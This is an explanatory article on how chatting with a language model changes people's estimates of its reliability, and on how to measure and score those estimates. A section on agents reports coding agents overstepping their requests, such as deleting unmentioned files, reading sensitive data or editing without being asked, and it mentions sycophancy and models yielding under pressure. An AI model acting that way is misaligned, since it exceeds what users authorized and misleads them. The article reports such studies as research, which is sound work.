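# How Conversation with an AI System Changes People's Estimates of Its Reliability

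## What it means to estimate an AI system's reliability

A reliability estimate is a person's stated probability that an AI system will answer correctly or behave in a given way. People who use chatbots make such judgments all the time, mostly without putting a number on them. Suppose a woman spends ten minutes asking a language model she has never used before about a recipe, a rental deposit, a spreadsheet formula and the causes of the First World War, and the answers look good to her. A researcher then shows her twenty new questions and asks how likely the model is to answer each one correctly. The conversation may have made her estimates more accurate, or it may only have made her more confident in them, and she would have trouble telling which.

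A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Developers usually train it further on people's judgments of its answers, but neither step guarantees that the answers are true. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that some false statements follow from ordinary statistical error, because a model cannot always separate them from facts, and that the usual tests make this worse by rewarding guesses over admissions of uncertainty. Training on human preferences can add to the problem. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) points out that the scoring model that stands in for human judgment is an imperfect proxy for truth, so plausible answers can score well whether or not they are correct, and a false answer can read as smoothly as a true one.

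### Estimate, trust and reliance

The woman's twenty numbers are estimates. Her trust is her attitude towards the model, which researchers usually measure with a rating scale. Her reliance is what she does with the output, for instance whether she pastes the spreadsheet formula into her accounts without checking it.

In *Trust in automation*, a review that researchers still cite heavily for its definition of trust, Lee and See (2004) distinguish reliability estimates, trust, and reliance using a scheme from social psychology. Beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behavior if circumstances allow. A reliability estimate is a belief, trust is an attitude, and reliance is a behavior. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she stands to lose something.

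A user's estimate of a model's reliability, her trust in it, and her reliance on it can each change while the other two stay the same. If she assumed the model got 80 percent of tax questions right and then reads that it gets 60 percent right, her estimate falls. She may still like the model as much as before and keep using it for rough drafts, where mistakes matter little. If she learns that the company sells its users' conversations, her trust may drop with no change in how often she expects a correct answer, and she will keep using the model if her employer provides nothing else. If a deadline moves up by a day, she may paste in an answer she would otherwise have checked, even though her opinion of the model hasn't changed.

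People's reliance on a system does not always match their trust in it. Lee and See describe operators who trust an automatic controller and intend to use it but have no time to engage it. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), a study based on interviews and think-aloud sessions, students credited teaching staff with more expertise but relied more on AI systems, which they could reach easily and use without social consequences. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of people making decisions with AI advice in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, and argue that trust ratings do not show whether people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. One person may trust a system because it agrees with her, and another may distrust it but have to use it.

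Rating scales can also mix estimates of reliability with other attitudes. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) describes a scale by Madsen and Gregor that treats perceived reliability as one of five parts of trust, along with perceived competence, understandability, faith and personal attachment. A user who grows fond of a chatbot can score higher on such a scale while expecting as many errors as before. The parts of trust may also differ in how they relate to reliance. In an experiment in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a chatbot's warmth and its tailoring to the user had no significant effect on reliance. Of the dimensions of trust, only trust in the chatbot's competence, the one closest to a reliability estimate, predicted reliance, and the link was modest (a standardized coefficient of 0.21, p = .04).

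Chat logs record what users type after each reply, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that they leave private beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved. To learn how reliable users think a system is, researchers have to ask them.

### Calibration and discrimination

An estimate can be good in two different ways, calibration and discrimination, as weather forecasting shows. Suppose it rains on three days in ten. A forecaster who announces a 30 percent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, because it rains on 30 percent of the days when she says 30 percent. But her forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella today, because it is the same every day. It lacks discrimination, which a verification guide from CAWCR, an Australian weather research body, explains as giving an outcome a higher probability on the occasions when it occurs.

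Suppose a colleague says 90 percent on every wet day and 60 percent on every dry day. He discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated, because it never rains when he says 60 percent, and his forecasts average 69 percent in a place where it rains on 30 percent of days. Anyone who had followed him for a month could correct for this and get excellent forecasts, which would be impossible with the forecaster who always says 30 percent.

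Weather forecasters are fairly well calibrated. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from American programs that forecasters can state probabilities reliably. *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts* found that the US National Weather Service's rain forecasts were relatively well calibrated but somewhat lacking in discrimination. Forecasters find out the next day whether it rained, which helps their calibration.

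The same two qualities apply to the woman's twenty numbers. If the model answers 14 of the questions correctly and she writes 70 percent beside every one, she knows how good the model is and has no idea when to check it. If she writes 95 percent beside the 14 it gets right and 85 beside the 6 it gets wrong, she knows where the trouble lies but expects far too little of it. (The Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, mixes both qualities into one number.)

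People can have a fair sense of which chatbots will have more of a trait and still misjudge the amount. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), participants wrote instructions for chatbots and predicted how strongly traits such as empathy would appear in them. For empathy, the predictions correlated with the measurements at 0.68, but participants consistently misjudged how much the chatbots would have. The measurements came from the model's internal activity, so they are only indirect evidence about what the chatbots went on to write.

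Overconfidence means being surer of one's predictions than their accuracy warrants, so a person can be overconfident while underestimating the model. For example, someone might give the model a 5 percent chance of solving each problem in an arithmetic set, of which it then solves 40 percent. That person underestimated the model and was also overconfident, because they were 95 percent sure it would fail on each problem and it failed on only 60 percent.

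### Why confidence can rise while accuracy stays flat

Psychologists knew long before chatbots that people can become more confident in their judgments without becoming more accurate. Stuart Oskamp's *Overconfidence in case-study judgments* (1965) starts from an experience common in clinical work, in which a psychologist gathers material about a client and comes to think that he knows the person pretty well. Oskamp had people read a case study in four parts and make judgments along the way. Early on, their mean confidence was 33 percent, fairly close to their accuracy. As they read on, their confidence grew, but their accuracy did not increase significantly. By the end, more than nine in ten were overconfident.

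Collins, in *Additional information*, recounts a similar test of horse-racing handicappers, who picked winners in races with ten horses. With five pieces of information, they picked 17 percent of the winners and expected to pick 19 percent. With forty, they still picked 17 percent but expected to pick more than 30 percent. Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008), in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, found in three studies that confidence rose more than accuracy as people received more information. They suggest that people don't account for the limits on how much information they can use. Extra information can also make judgments worse. In a betting experiment in *The illusion of knowledge* (2007), sports fans who knew the teams' names earned less money but still believed that the names helped.

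None of these people were judging an AI system, and a chat differs from a racing form in that the user chooses what to ask. But chatting adds another problem, because users miss errors. If a model answers 70 percent of questions correctly and a user notices half of its mistakes, it will appear to her to be right 85 percent of the time. Asking two hundred questions instead of ten will make her more confident in that figure but won't correct it.

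### ELIZA and early research on automation

People have asked how conversation changes beliefs about a machine for about as long as chatbots have existed. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program of the same name that held typed conversations by following simple rules. The program scanned a sentence for keywords, matched it to a template and put the remaining words into a stock phrase, so "I am" followed by any words could become "How long have you been" followed by the same words. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, because a therapist can plausibly seem to know nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum saw that users credited the program with knowledge and insight that they were supplying themselves.

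Weizenbaum asked what users who know they are talking to a machine come to believe about it through conversation. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA solely to study such interpretations, though he never used it for that research. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*, he instead set out to demonstrate a technical capacity, and the users' reactions alarmed him. He later recalled that his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to ELIZA in private. In 1976 he wrote that "extremely short exposures" to a simple program could produce delusional thinking in normal people.

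The ELIZA effect is the habit of reading human qualities into a program. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues that ChatGPT encourages this habit, while granting that ChatGPT is far more complex than ELIZA. The ELIZA stories are weak evidence about reliability estimates because they concern the feeling that a machine understands. ELIZA's therapist script gave no factual answers, so there was no accuracy to overestimate.

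Research on industrial automation could measure outcomes. *Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports two experiments in which operators supervised a simulated process-control plant. Operators used the automation they trusted and did the work by hand where they distrusted it. The more they trusted the automation, the less they monitored it. Experience may therefore not correct mistaken estimates of reliability, since an operator who stops monitoring the automation won't see its failures.

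The central idea of Lee and See's review is that trust in a system should match what the system can do, a match they call calibration. People misuse a system when they trust it beyond its capability. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Too little trust leads people to leave a good system unused, as some paper-mill operators did when they rejected automatic controllers. Lee and See also discuss resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability and is close to discrimination. They also ask whether trust attaches to a particular function or to the machine as a whole. This question has become more pressing because an autopilot has a handful of modes, while people can ask a language model about anything, so a single level of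 trust in the model can be right on average but wrong on nearly every topic.

### Evidence or persuasion

A conversation gives a user much more information than a control panel does, but it isn't obvious how that information should affect her estimate of the system's reliability. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) describe competing expectations in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* One is that conversation might provide evidence of competence. A user can press for reasons, test the model on a subject she knows and catch it in a contradiction, all of which should improve her estimates. Studies of human advisers offer some support for this. In some cases, such as when an adviser's guesses were much worse than their own, people adjusted to the adviser's quality without ever learning the right answers.

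But conversation might also persuade people that a model is more reliable than it is. Rhetoric, an agreeable manner and an air of confidence could inflate their estimates whatever the model's accuracy. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) observe in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* that a model's disposition can shift while its tone stays the same, so the text may give no warning.

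Experiments by Jones and colleagues support the worry to some extent. Participants discussed five reasoning questions with an assistant set up to argue for right or wrong answers. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to side with a consistently helpful assistant 67 percent of the time and a consistently unhelpful one 21 percent of the time. Without that feedback, they sided with the helpful assistant 38 percent of the time and the unhelpful one 48 percent, so they had learned nothing useful from five conversations about which kind they had. However, these percentages measure reliance, and a person can doubt an assistant in general and still be persuaded by it on a particular question. An assistant that always argues for the wrong answer is also unusual.

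Both expectations could be partly right. A chat might teach the woman which topics the model handles badly and still leave all her estimates too high. A rise in her estimate also doesn't show much by itself about whether good evidence or persuasive cues caused it. Suppose she starts out expecting the model to be right 60 percent of the time. If its true rate is 80 percent, both would raise her estimate. If its true rate is 40 percent, good evidence should lower her estimate, while persuasive cues should still raise it.

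## Choosing what people predict and scoring their answers

To find out whether ten minutes of chat improved the woman's estimates, a researcher has to ask her for a prediction that can be marked right or wrong. "Will the model answer question 12 correctly?" is therefore a better question than "How reliable is this model?", but the researcher needs to know the correct answer and decide how to score her prediction if the model gets it right on one try and wrong on the next. Some useful predictions are about something other than correctness, such as whether the model will abandon a true claim when a user objects.

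### Whether the model will be right

The broadest thing people can predict is overall accuracy, the share of a set of questions that the model answers correctly. Researchers measure it by running the model on questions with known answers. Comparing a person's estimate with the measured accuracy shows whether she expects too much or too little of the model, but not whether she knows which kinds of questions it gets wrong. People may not expect errors to cluster in particular kinds of questions. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants assumed that an AI agent's different abilities were closely correlated, even after they had seen evidence against this.

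How many questions a model answers correctly depends on which questions the researchers choose. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) picked 350 multiple-choice questions on which GPT-3.5's confidence ranged from low to nearly certain, and the model answered 55 percent of them correctly. A participant thinking of everyday questions might sensibly expect a higher figure. She would seem to overestimate the model when she had actually misjudged how hard the questions were, so participants should at least see some sample questions before giving their estimates.

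The count also depends on the number of tries. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, in groups of four close variants, and ran each question six times. On a single try, the five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time. Their estimated chance of getting all four variants right on four tries each averaged 85.8 percent. If a model is right on c of n recorded tries, the formulas for one question are:

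Chance of success on one try = c / n

Chance of success on all of k tries = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k tries out of n. If a model is right on five of six tries, one try picked at random from the six has an 83 percent chance of being right. Four tries picked at random have a 33 percent chance of all being right, and at least one of them is certain to be right. "Will it get this right?" could refer to any of these, so the researcher has to say how many tries count.

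A narrower prediction is about a single answer the model has already given. Steyvers and colleagues showed participants a question with the model's answer and explanation, and asked for the probability that the answer was correct. Because the answer is fixed, variation between reruns doesn't matter. Multiple-choice answers can be checked against an answer key. A correct short trivia answer can be worded in many ways, so the researchers had another model judge whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer. People also scored the answers to the 336 questions in the experiment, and their scores matched the model's on 97 percent of them.

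This task shows whether people can tell a good answer from a bad one by reading it, but their knowledge of the subject also affects their judgments. A chemist who spots a mistake about acids may know a lot about acids and nothing about the model. Steyvers and colleagues reduced this problem by using multiple-choice questions that were too hard for most participants. When participants overrode the model's answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of those questions.

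The woman's twenty new questions are a different task, because she has no answer to inspect. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), people saw how a person or a language model had answered one question and predicted whether the same person or model would get another one right. The questions came from high school chemistry and simple logic. Predicting success on a new question is the most direct test of whether a conversation taught someone about a model, since she has to rely on her idea of the model. Her prediction will still partly reflect how hard she thinks the question is, and the model may get the same question right on one run and wrong on the next.

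### Why one run is not enough

A language model normally picks each piece of text with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. Researchers often lower the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, until the model always picks the most likely next piece, but the output can still vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes most of the remaining variation to server load. A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which its chips add numbers. Because computers round, a different order gives a slightly different sum. According to *GYROval* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab got 80 different texts from 1,000 runs of a large model at temperature zero. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that when a model reasons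 at length before answering, a small rounding difference near the start can lead to different reasoning and affect accuracy.

Temperature zero can also misrepresent the model that people use. Suppose a model chooses between two one-word answers and, in ordinary use, gives the right one 60 percent of the time. At temperature zero it will give the right one nearly every time, and a user who correctly estimated 60 percent will look too pessimistic.

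It is usually better to run the question several times and treat the truth as a rate. Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, ran each question ten times and measured rerun consistency, the chance that another run produces the same answer. Consistency has to be kept separate from accuracy because a model can be consistently wrong. Ten runs give only a rough estimate. If a model's true success rate on a question is 70 percent, the rate over ten runs will typically be off by about 14 percentage points.

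### What the model will do

A user may also want to know what drives a model's answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this with counterfactual questions in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. In one of their tasks, a model reads a description of a patient, says whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. An observer then reads about a second patient, who differs in one or two features such as age, and predicts what the model will answer. The prediction is correct if it matches the model's answer, whether or not the second patient actually has heart disease.

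The follow-up question should differ only slightly from the original. Mayne and colleagues borrow an example in which a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because a hummingbird weighs two grams and a pea weighs one. If the next question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, an observer who understood the reasoning perfectly could still predict the wrong answer, because she doesn't know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

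With only one output for each description, some changes of answer that look like effects of age may be chance differences between runs. Levy and colleagues dealt with this by keeping only questions that the model answered the same way in at least seven of ten runs. They then removed one part of each question, ran the shortened version ten more times and measured how much less often the original answer appeared.

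Some questions have no right answer, so a prediction is correct if it matches what the model chooses. Mayne and colleagues included moral dilemmas of this kind, in which a car must hit one group of pedestrians or another. A participant can't predict these choices by knowing the subject, as a chemist could with chemistry questions. She may instead project, predicting what she would choose herself, so researchers should record her own choice too. A model's choice can also depend on which option comes first, so *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) presents comparisons in both orders and samples the model several times.

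Traits such as flattery are harder to score because people disagree about what counts. One solution is to count a specific behavior. *Strangers to Themselves* measures how often models give in under pressure, so a prediction of "three times in ten" can be checked against the actual rate. The models in that work were predicting their own behavior, but one of its comparisons would also suit studies of people. The average rate among other models predicted a model's behavior better than the model's own predictions did, even in the most generous version of the test. If the woman can't beat a guess based on how chatbots behave in general, she hasn't shown that she learned anything about this one.

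Another solution is to measure the trait inside the model. Karny and colleagues had participants rate a chatbot on six traits, including sycophancy (flattering or giving in to the user), and compared the ratings with scores from the model's internal activity. To check the scores, they generated instructions meant to produce each trait at ten levels. The scores followed the intended levels closely, and three people who rated a sample of the instructions were off by an average of about one point out of ten. However, these scores describe the model's state just before it replies, and participants see only the reply.

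A chatbot can also change during a conversation, so Karny and colleagues scored it at the start, at the end and on average over all turns. They made the average their main standard because participants were judging the whole conversation. That is reasonable, but the instructions didn't tell participants which of the three to rate.

The last kind of prediction concerns agents, systems that act on a user's behalf by running commands or editing files. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that do more than the user asked. For example, a user might ask an agent to tidy a folder, and the agent also deletes the only copy of some passwords. The researchers logged every command and compared the files before and after. They counted an action as overeager if the request didn't authorize it and it either changed something or read sensitive data. They used fixed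 rules to identify these actions. In a check of 50 runs, the rules flagged every case that a human reviewer did, but about a quarter of the flagged cases were false alarms.

Small differences in the set-up greatly changed how often agents overstepped. Claude Code, running the model GLM-4.6, overstepped in none of 76 scenarios when the request spelled out what it could touch, and in 17.1 percent when the researchers deleted that passage. Another model, Sonnet 4.6, overstepped in 1.1 percent of runs inside one agent product and 27.7 percent inside another. A question like "Will this model delete files I didn't mention?" therefore can't be answered unless it specifies the product and the instructions.

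The number of scenarios also matters. Qu and colleagues got similar rates, between 11.4 and 12.8 percent, in three repetitions on a set of 500. On the 76 scenarios, two repetitions with another model gave 6.6 and 21.1 percent. A participant who predicted 15 percent would look too pessimistic compared with the first result and too optimistic compared with the second.

People can disagree about what happened even when they have a full log. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real coding sessions and had an AI system continue each one in the user's role, asking only "how" and "why" questions. Depending on the model, the agents edited files in 6 to 31 of the 100 continuations, though nobody had asked for a change. A person who checked ten of the verdicts agreed with seven. All three disagreements were about edits to comments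 or documents, which counted under the written rules but which the person had ignored. Participants need to see those rules before they predict, or they may be predicting something else. Lim and Neo ran each continuation only once, so their figures are better evidence of how often a model makes unrequested edits than of whether it will make them in a given session.

### Why a trust scale cannot replace a probability

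After choosing an event, the researcher could still use a trust scale instead of asking for probabilities. In a common one, participants rate three statements on a seven-point scale. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) quotes the statements as "I could trust the AI tool", "I was confident in the AI tool" and "The AI tool was reliable".

Suppose the woman's average rises from 4 to 6 after her chat. A 6 doesn't correspond to any number of correct answers, so we can't tell whether her estimate became more or less accurate. Another user might give a 6 to a model they expect to be right 70 percent of the time, because that is enough for recipes. The scale is still useful because, according to *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), it responds to changes in a system's trustworthiness and predicts whether people intend to rely on that system.

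Observing whether people rely on a system can't replace asking them for a probability either, because they may rely on it for convenience, as the students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* did.

The wording of the probability question matters too. A researcher could ask what percentage of the twenty questions the model will get right, or ask for the chance that it gets one randomly chosen question right. Healy's guide to measuring beliefs, *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, recommends asking about the single random question. Someone asked for a percentage may think several values are possible, perhaps 60 or 80 percent, so when they give one figure, it is unclear whether they mean the most likely value, the median or the average.

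### Rewarding honest probabilities

People may shade their answers, for instance to look decisive or to avoid an embarrassing miss. The Brier score removes the advantage of doing so. Its formula uses p for each stated probability, o for the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) and N for the number of estimates:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Suppose someone believes that an answer has an 80 percent chance of being right. If she reports 80 percent, her expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. If she reports 70 percent it is 0.17, and if she reports 100 percent it is 0.20. Her expected penalty is lowest when she reports what she believes. If the penalty were the distance between p and o without squaring, she would expect 0.32 for reporting 80 percent and only 0.20 for reporting 100 percent, so she would do better to exaggerate. Statisticians call a rule that favors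 honesty a proper scoring rule, and *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?* (2026) traces the use of such rules in forecasting back to Brier's 1950 paper.

Paying people according to the Brier score brings in their attitude to risk. A cautious person may move towards 50 percent because that makes her pay more predictable. Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, solved this in theory by paying in chances to win a fixed prize. If a person reports probability q, her chance of winning is:

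1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens

1 − q² if it doesn't

A report of 80 percent therefore gives a 96 percent chance of the prize if the event happens and a 36 percent chance if it doesn't. For someone who believes the event is 80 percent likely, that is an 84 percent chance overall, the highest any report can give. Reporting their true belief gives people the best chance of the prize, however cautious they are about risk.

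Explaining the rule's incentives to participants can make their reports less truthful. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, told participants the exact probability that a hidden urn was red and then asked them to report it, with an $8 prize under this rule. Participants who saw the numerical incentives often gave false reports, usually too close to 50 percent. Those who saw no numbers misreported much less and showed no systematic bias. An earlier version, *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020), reported an error rate above 40 percent with full information and found that only 15 percent of participants consistently reported the truth.

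Someone who believes there is an 80 percent chance that the urn is red but reports 70 percent lowers her chance of winning by 5 percentage points if it is red and raises it by 15 if it is blue. Overall, her chance falls by only one point, so it is tempting to underreport as protection against a blue urn.

A pull towards the middle is a serious flaw in research on overconfidence because it makes overconfident people look well calibrated. Danz and colleagues saw something similar when they repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition. They reproduced the original finding that men were more overconfident than women only when they left out the numerical incentives.

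Paying participants for accuracy may not be worth the trouble in an online study. *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (2021) compared two such schemes with a flat fee and found that participants paid the flat fee took the least time and were, on average, just as accurate in reporting known probabilities. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, found that the incentive schemes required significantly more mental effort than simply asking. A flat fee with a clear question is defensible for most studies. If there is a prize, researchers can tell participants that honest answers give them the best chance of winning it and leave out the table of payoffs.

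### Scoring ten questions before and after a chat

Suppose a model answers 7 of 10 questions correctly. Before talking to it, two users each give it a 70 percent chance of being right on every question. After both chat with the model, User A gives it 90 percent on every question. User B gives it 85 percent on seven questions and 45 percent on the other three. The model gets six of those seven right and one of those three.

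| | Both users before | User A after | User B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 70% | 90% | 73% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.157 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Area under the curve (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.76 |

The Brier score before the chat is (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21. After the chat, User A's score is (7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.25. Her score improved a little on each of the seven correct answers but worsened by more on each of the three wrong ones. User B's score is (6 × 0.15² + 0.85² + 0.55² + 2 × 0.45²) / 10, or about 0.157.

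Calibration error puts estimates of similar size into groups, or bins, and compares the average estimate in each with the share of correct answers. Steyvers and colleagues use the standard version:

Calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |average estimate in bin b − share correct in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of estimates in the bin. User A has one bin, with an average estimate of 0.90 and a share correct of 0.70, so her error is 0.20. User B has two bins. Her estimates are almost perfect in the larger bin (an average of 0.85, with six in seven answers correct) and somewhat high in the smaller one (an average of 0.45, with one in three correct), so her total error is 0.04. She is therefore slightly worse calibrated than before, although she has become a much better judge of the model.

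The area under the curve measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one:

Area under the curve = (pairs in the right order + half of the ties) / all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer

With seven correct answers and three wrong ones there are 21 pairs. User B orders 12 of them properly, ties on 8 and gets one backwards, for a score of 16/21, or about 0.76. User A ties on every pair and stays at 0.50, the same as guessing. (The formula that Steyvers and colleagues print leaves out the half points for ties, which would give User A a zero.)

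User A only became more confident, while User B learned which answers to doubt. Researchers who recorded only average estimates would have seen User A's rise by 20 points and User B's by 3, and might have concluded that the chat helped User A more.

The Brier score can be broken into parts that show how the other two measures fit together:

Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination

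Uncertainty is the share correct times the share wrong, here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the users have no control over it. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each bin's estimate and its share correct. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each bin's share correct and the overall share. Both averages give larger bins more weight. User A's score is 0.21 + 0.04 − 0, and User B's is about 0.21 + 0.004 − 0.058.

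Because of the uncertainty term, Brier scores for different models or different events aren't directly comparable. If an agent misuses a colleague's password in 2 sessions out of 100, a person who says "never" every time scores 0.02, which is close to a perfect 0 but shows no insight into the agent. Scores should therefore be compared with a baseline, such as the score for giving the overall rate every time. Chance variation in a model's answers also affects scores. If a model gets a certain question right on 70 percent of tries, a user who predicts exactly 70 percent still receives an average penalty of 0.21 per try. Comparing the user's estimate with the measured rate avoids this penalty.

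Ten questions are also far too few for a real study. If User B had picked her three doubtful questions at random, she would have caught at least two of the three wrong answers about 18 percent of the time. Calibration error needs especially many questions, because if a person gives only four estimates near 70 percent, the share of those answers that are correct can't be exactly 70 percent. Steyvers and colleagues had 40 estimates per participant and still computed calibration error only for whole groups, which lets one person's excessive optimism cancel out another's pessimism.

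Trait ratings call for another formula, because there is no event that happens or fails to happen. Karny and colleagues put ratings and measured scores on a common scale from −1 to 1 and took the root mean squared error across the six traits:

Root mean squared error = √[(1/6) × Σ (rating − measured score)²]

The measure gives large misses extra weight. A participant who is off by 0.1 on five traits and by 0.9 on the sixth has an error of 0.38, while her average miss is 0.23. The measure also depends on how people use the scale. Someone who ranks the traits perfectly but uses only the middle of the scale can still have a large error, and that error may shrink later because she has learned what the numbers mean rather than how the chatbot behaves.

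### Measuring what an explanation adds

Some experiments ask only for a prediction of what the model will answer, with no probability. If observers predict better after reading the model's explanation, the difference in accuracy is the simulatability gain. A gain of five percentage points means more for someone who was already at 90 percent than for someone at 50, so Mayne and colleagues divide it by the largest gain that was possible:

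Normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80 to 85 percent, the result is 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25, so the explanation removed a quarter of the errors. A value of 1 means observers with the explanation predict perfectly, 0 means it didn't help, and a negative value means it made their predictions worse. A drop from 80 to 76 percent gives −0.2.

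Observers see the model's answer to the original question in both conditions, so the gain measures only what the explanation adds to that answer. Mayne and colleagues used other language models as observers and found positive gains for all 18 models they tested. The formula would work equally well with people as observers, and it would also work with a conversation in place of an explanation.

The figure becomes unstable when observers do well without help. If they already predict 98 of 100 answers correctly, one more correct prediction raises the figure from 0 to 0.5. Because the figure is an average, an explanation that helps half the observers and misleads the other half can score zero. The figure also does not measure confidence, so an observer who makes the same predictions with and without the explanation adds nothing to the gain, even if she went from unsure to certain.

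### Asking people how well they predict

Overconfidence concerns a person's own predictions, so researchers need to ask about those predictions separately. For example, a participant who rates a chatbot as very honest hasn't said how sure she is. Karny and colleagues therefore asked people, before and after the experiment, to rate on seven-point scales how well they could predict the chatbot's behavior, and had them rate their trust separately. If people rate their own ability higher afterward but their errors don't go down, they have become more confident without becoming more accurate.

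Probabilities give some information about people's confidence. User A, who says 90 percent, is in effect predicting that every answer will be correct and claiming to be 90 percent sure, and she is right 70 percent of the time. But probabilities can also hide a change in confidence. Suppose a user says 70 percent before her chat because she has no idea and has to say something, and 70 percent afterwards because she feels she knows how reliable the model is. Her Brier score is the same, but she may now check fewer answers.

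A seven-point scale can show that confidence rose while accuracy stayed the same, but not that confidence was too high to begin with, because nobody can say which rating an error of 0.38 deserves. A question with a checkable answer can reveal overconfidence. After the woman has predicted, yes or no, whether the model will get each of the twenty questions right, the researcher can ask her how many of those predictions will prove correct. If she says 17 and the count is 12, she is overconfident by five, whether she expected too much of the model or too little.

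## Comparing predictions before and after a conversation

Suppose a participant predicts how a model will do on twenty questions, chats with it for ten minutes, then makes predictions for a second set, and her Brier score improves from 0.24 to 0.20. The chat may have taught her something about the model. But she may also have got used to giving probabilities, or the second set of questions may have been easier to predict, or she might have learned just as much by reading someone else's chat. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need to compare her with other participants.

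### Building the experiment

Without predictions from before the chat, a researcher who finds that users overestimate a model afterwards could blame the chat for an opinion the users already held. Researchers also have to ask the same question both times. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), 60 participants had an average score of 3.57 for trust in automation in general before using a chatbot, and 3.85 for trust in that particular chatbot afterwards. Because the two scores measured different things, the 0.28-point difference doesn't necessarily mean that using the chatbot raised participants' trust.

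If people choose whether to chat, those who do may already know more about chatbots or like them better, and the researcher may mistake that difference for an effect of the chat. Random assignment prevents this by making large groups similar on average before the chat, even in ways that nobody measured.

One of those groups should have no contact with the system, because people form opinions about AI even without a conversation. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, had 601 people play a game for money in which a predictor had supposedly guessed their choice in advance. The predictor was an AI system for some players and a random generator for others. Some players in the AI version first had an eight-turn chat with GPT-4.1, which asked about a recent purchase, described their personality and ended by hinting that it knew what they would do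 next.

After choosing, but before seeing the result, players estimated how often the predictor would match their choice in 100 games. The average estimate was 62.9 among those who had chatted with the AI, 62.1 among those who had only read that an AI was making the prediction, and 49.7 among those who had tried out the random generator. The chat itself therefore accounts for little of the 13-point difference between the first and last groups. The AI in this game made no real predictions and each player gave only one estimate, so the experiment can't show whether anyone's estimates became more accurate.

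A no-contact group that makes its predictions twice also shows how much people improve just by repeating the task. If this group improves as much as the people who chatted, the chat doesn't explain the improvement.

The woman could also learn from the answers in her chat just by reading them. To test this, a researcher can give each chat transcript to another participant, who reads it for as long as the conversation took. If the readers improve as much as the talkers, the answers were the useful part. If the talkers improve more, choosing their own questions may have helped. The comparison is fair only if both groups get the same information and the same amount of time. Otherwise, the researcher could mistake the effect of extra information or time for an effect of talking.

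The test after the conversation should use new questions. A participant who has already seen a question can type it into the chat and read the model's answer. She will then predict that answer well without knowing any more about how the model will answer the other questions, and the researcher may mistake her memory for an understanding of the model. The new questions may be easier or harder than the old ones, so half of the participants should get set A first and the other half set B first.

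An AI's actual accuracy can also change during a study. In another experiment by Naito and Shirado, 201 people played five rounds against an AI that made the same prediction every time. The players' average estimate of its accuracy stayed at about 57.6 percent, but its actual accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 percent because the players changed their own choices. Their average estimate therefore went from about 7 points too high to less than 2 points too low.

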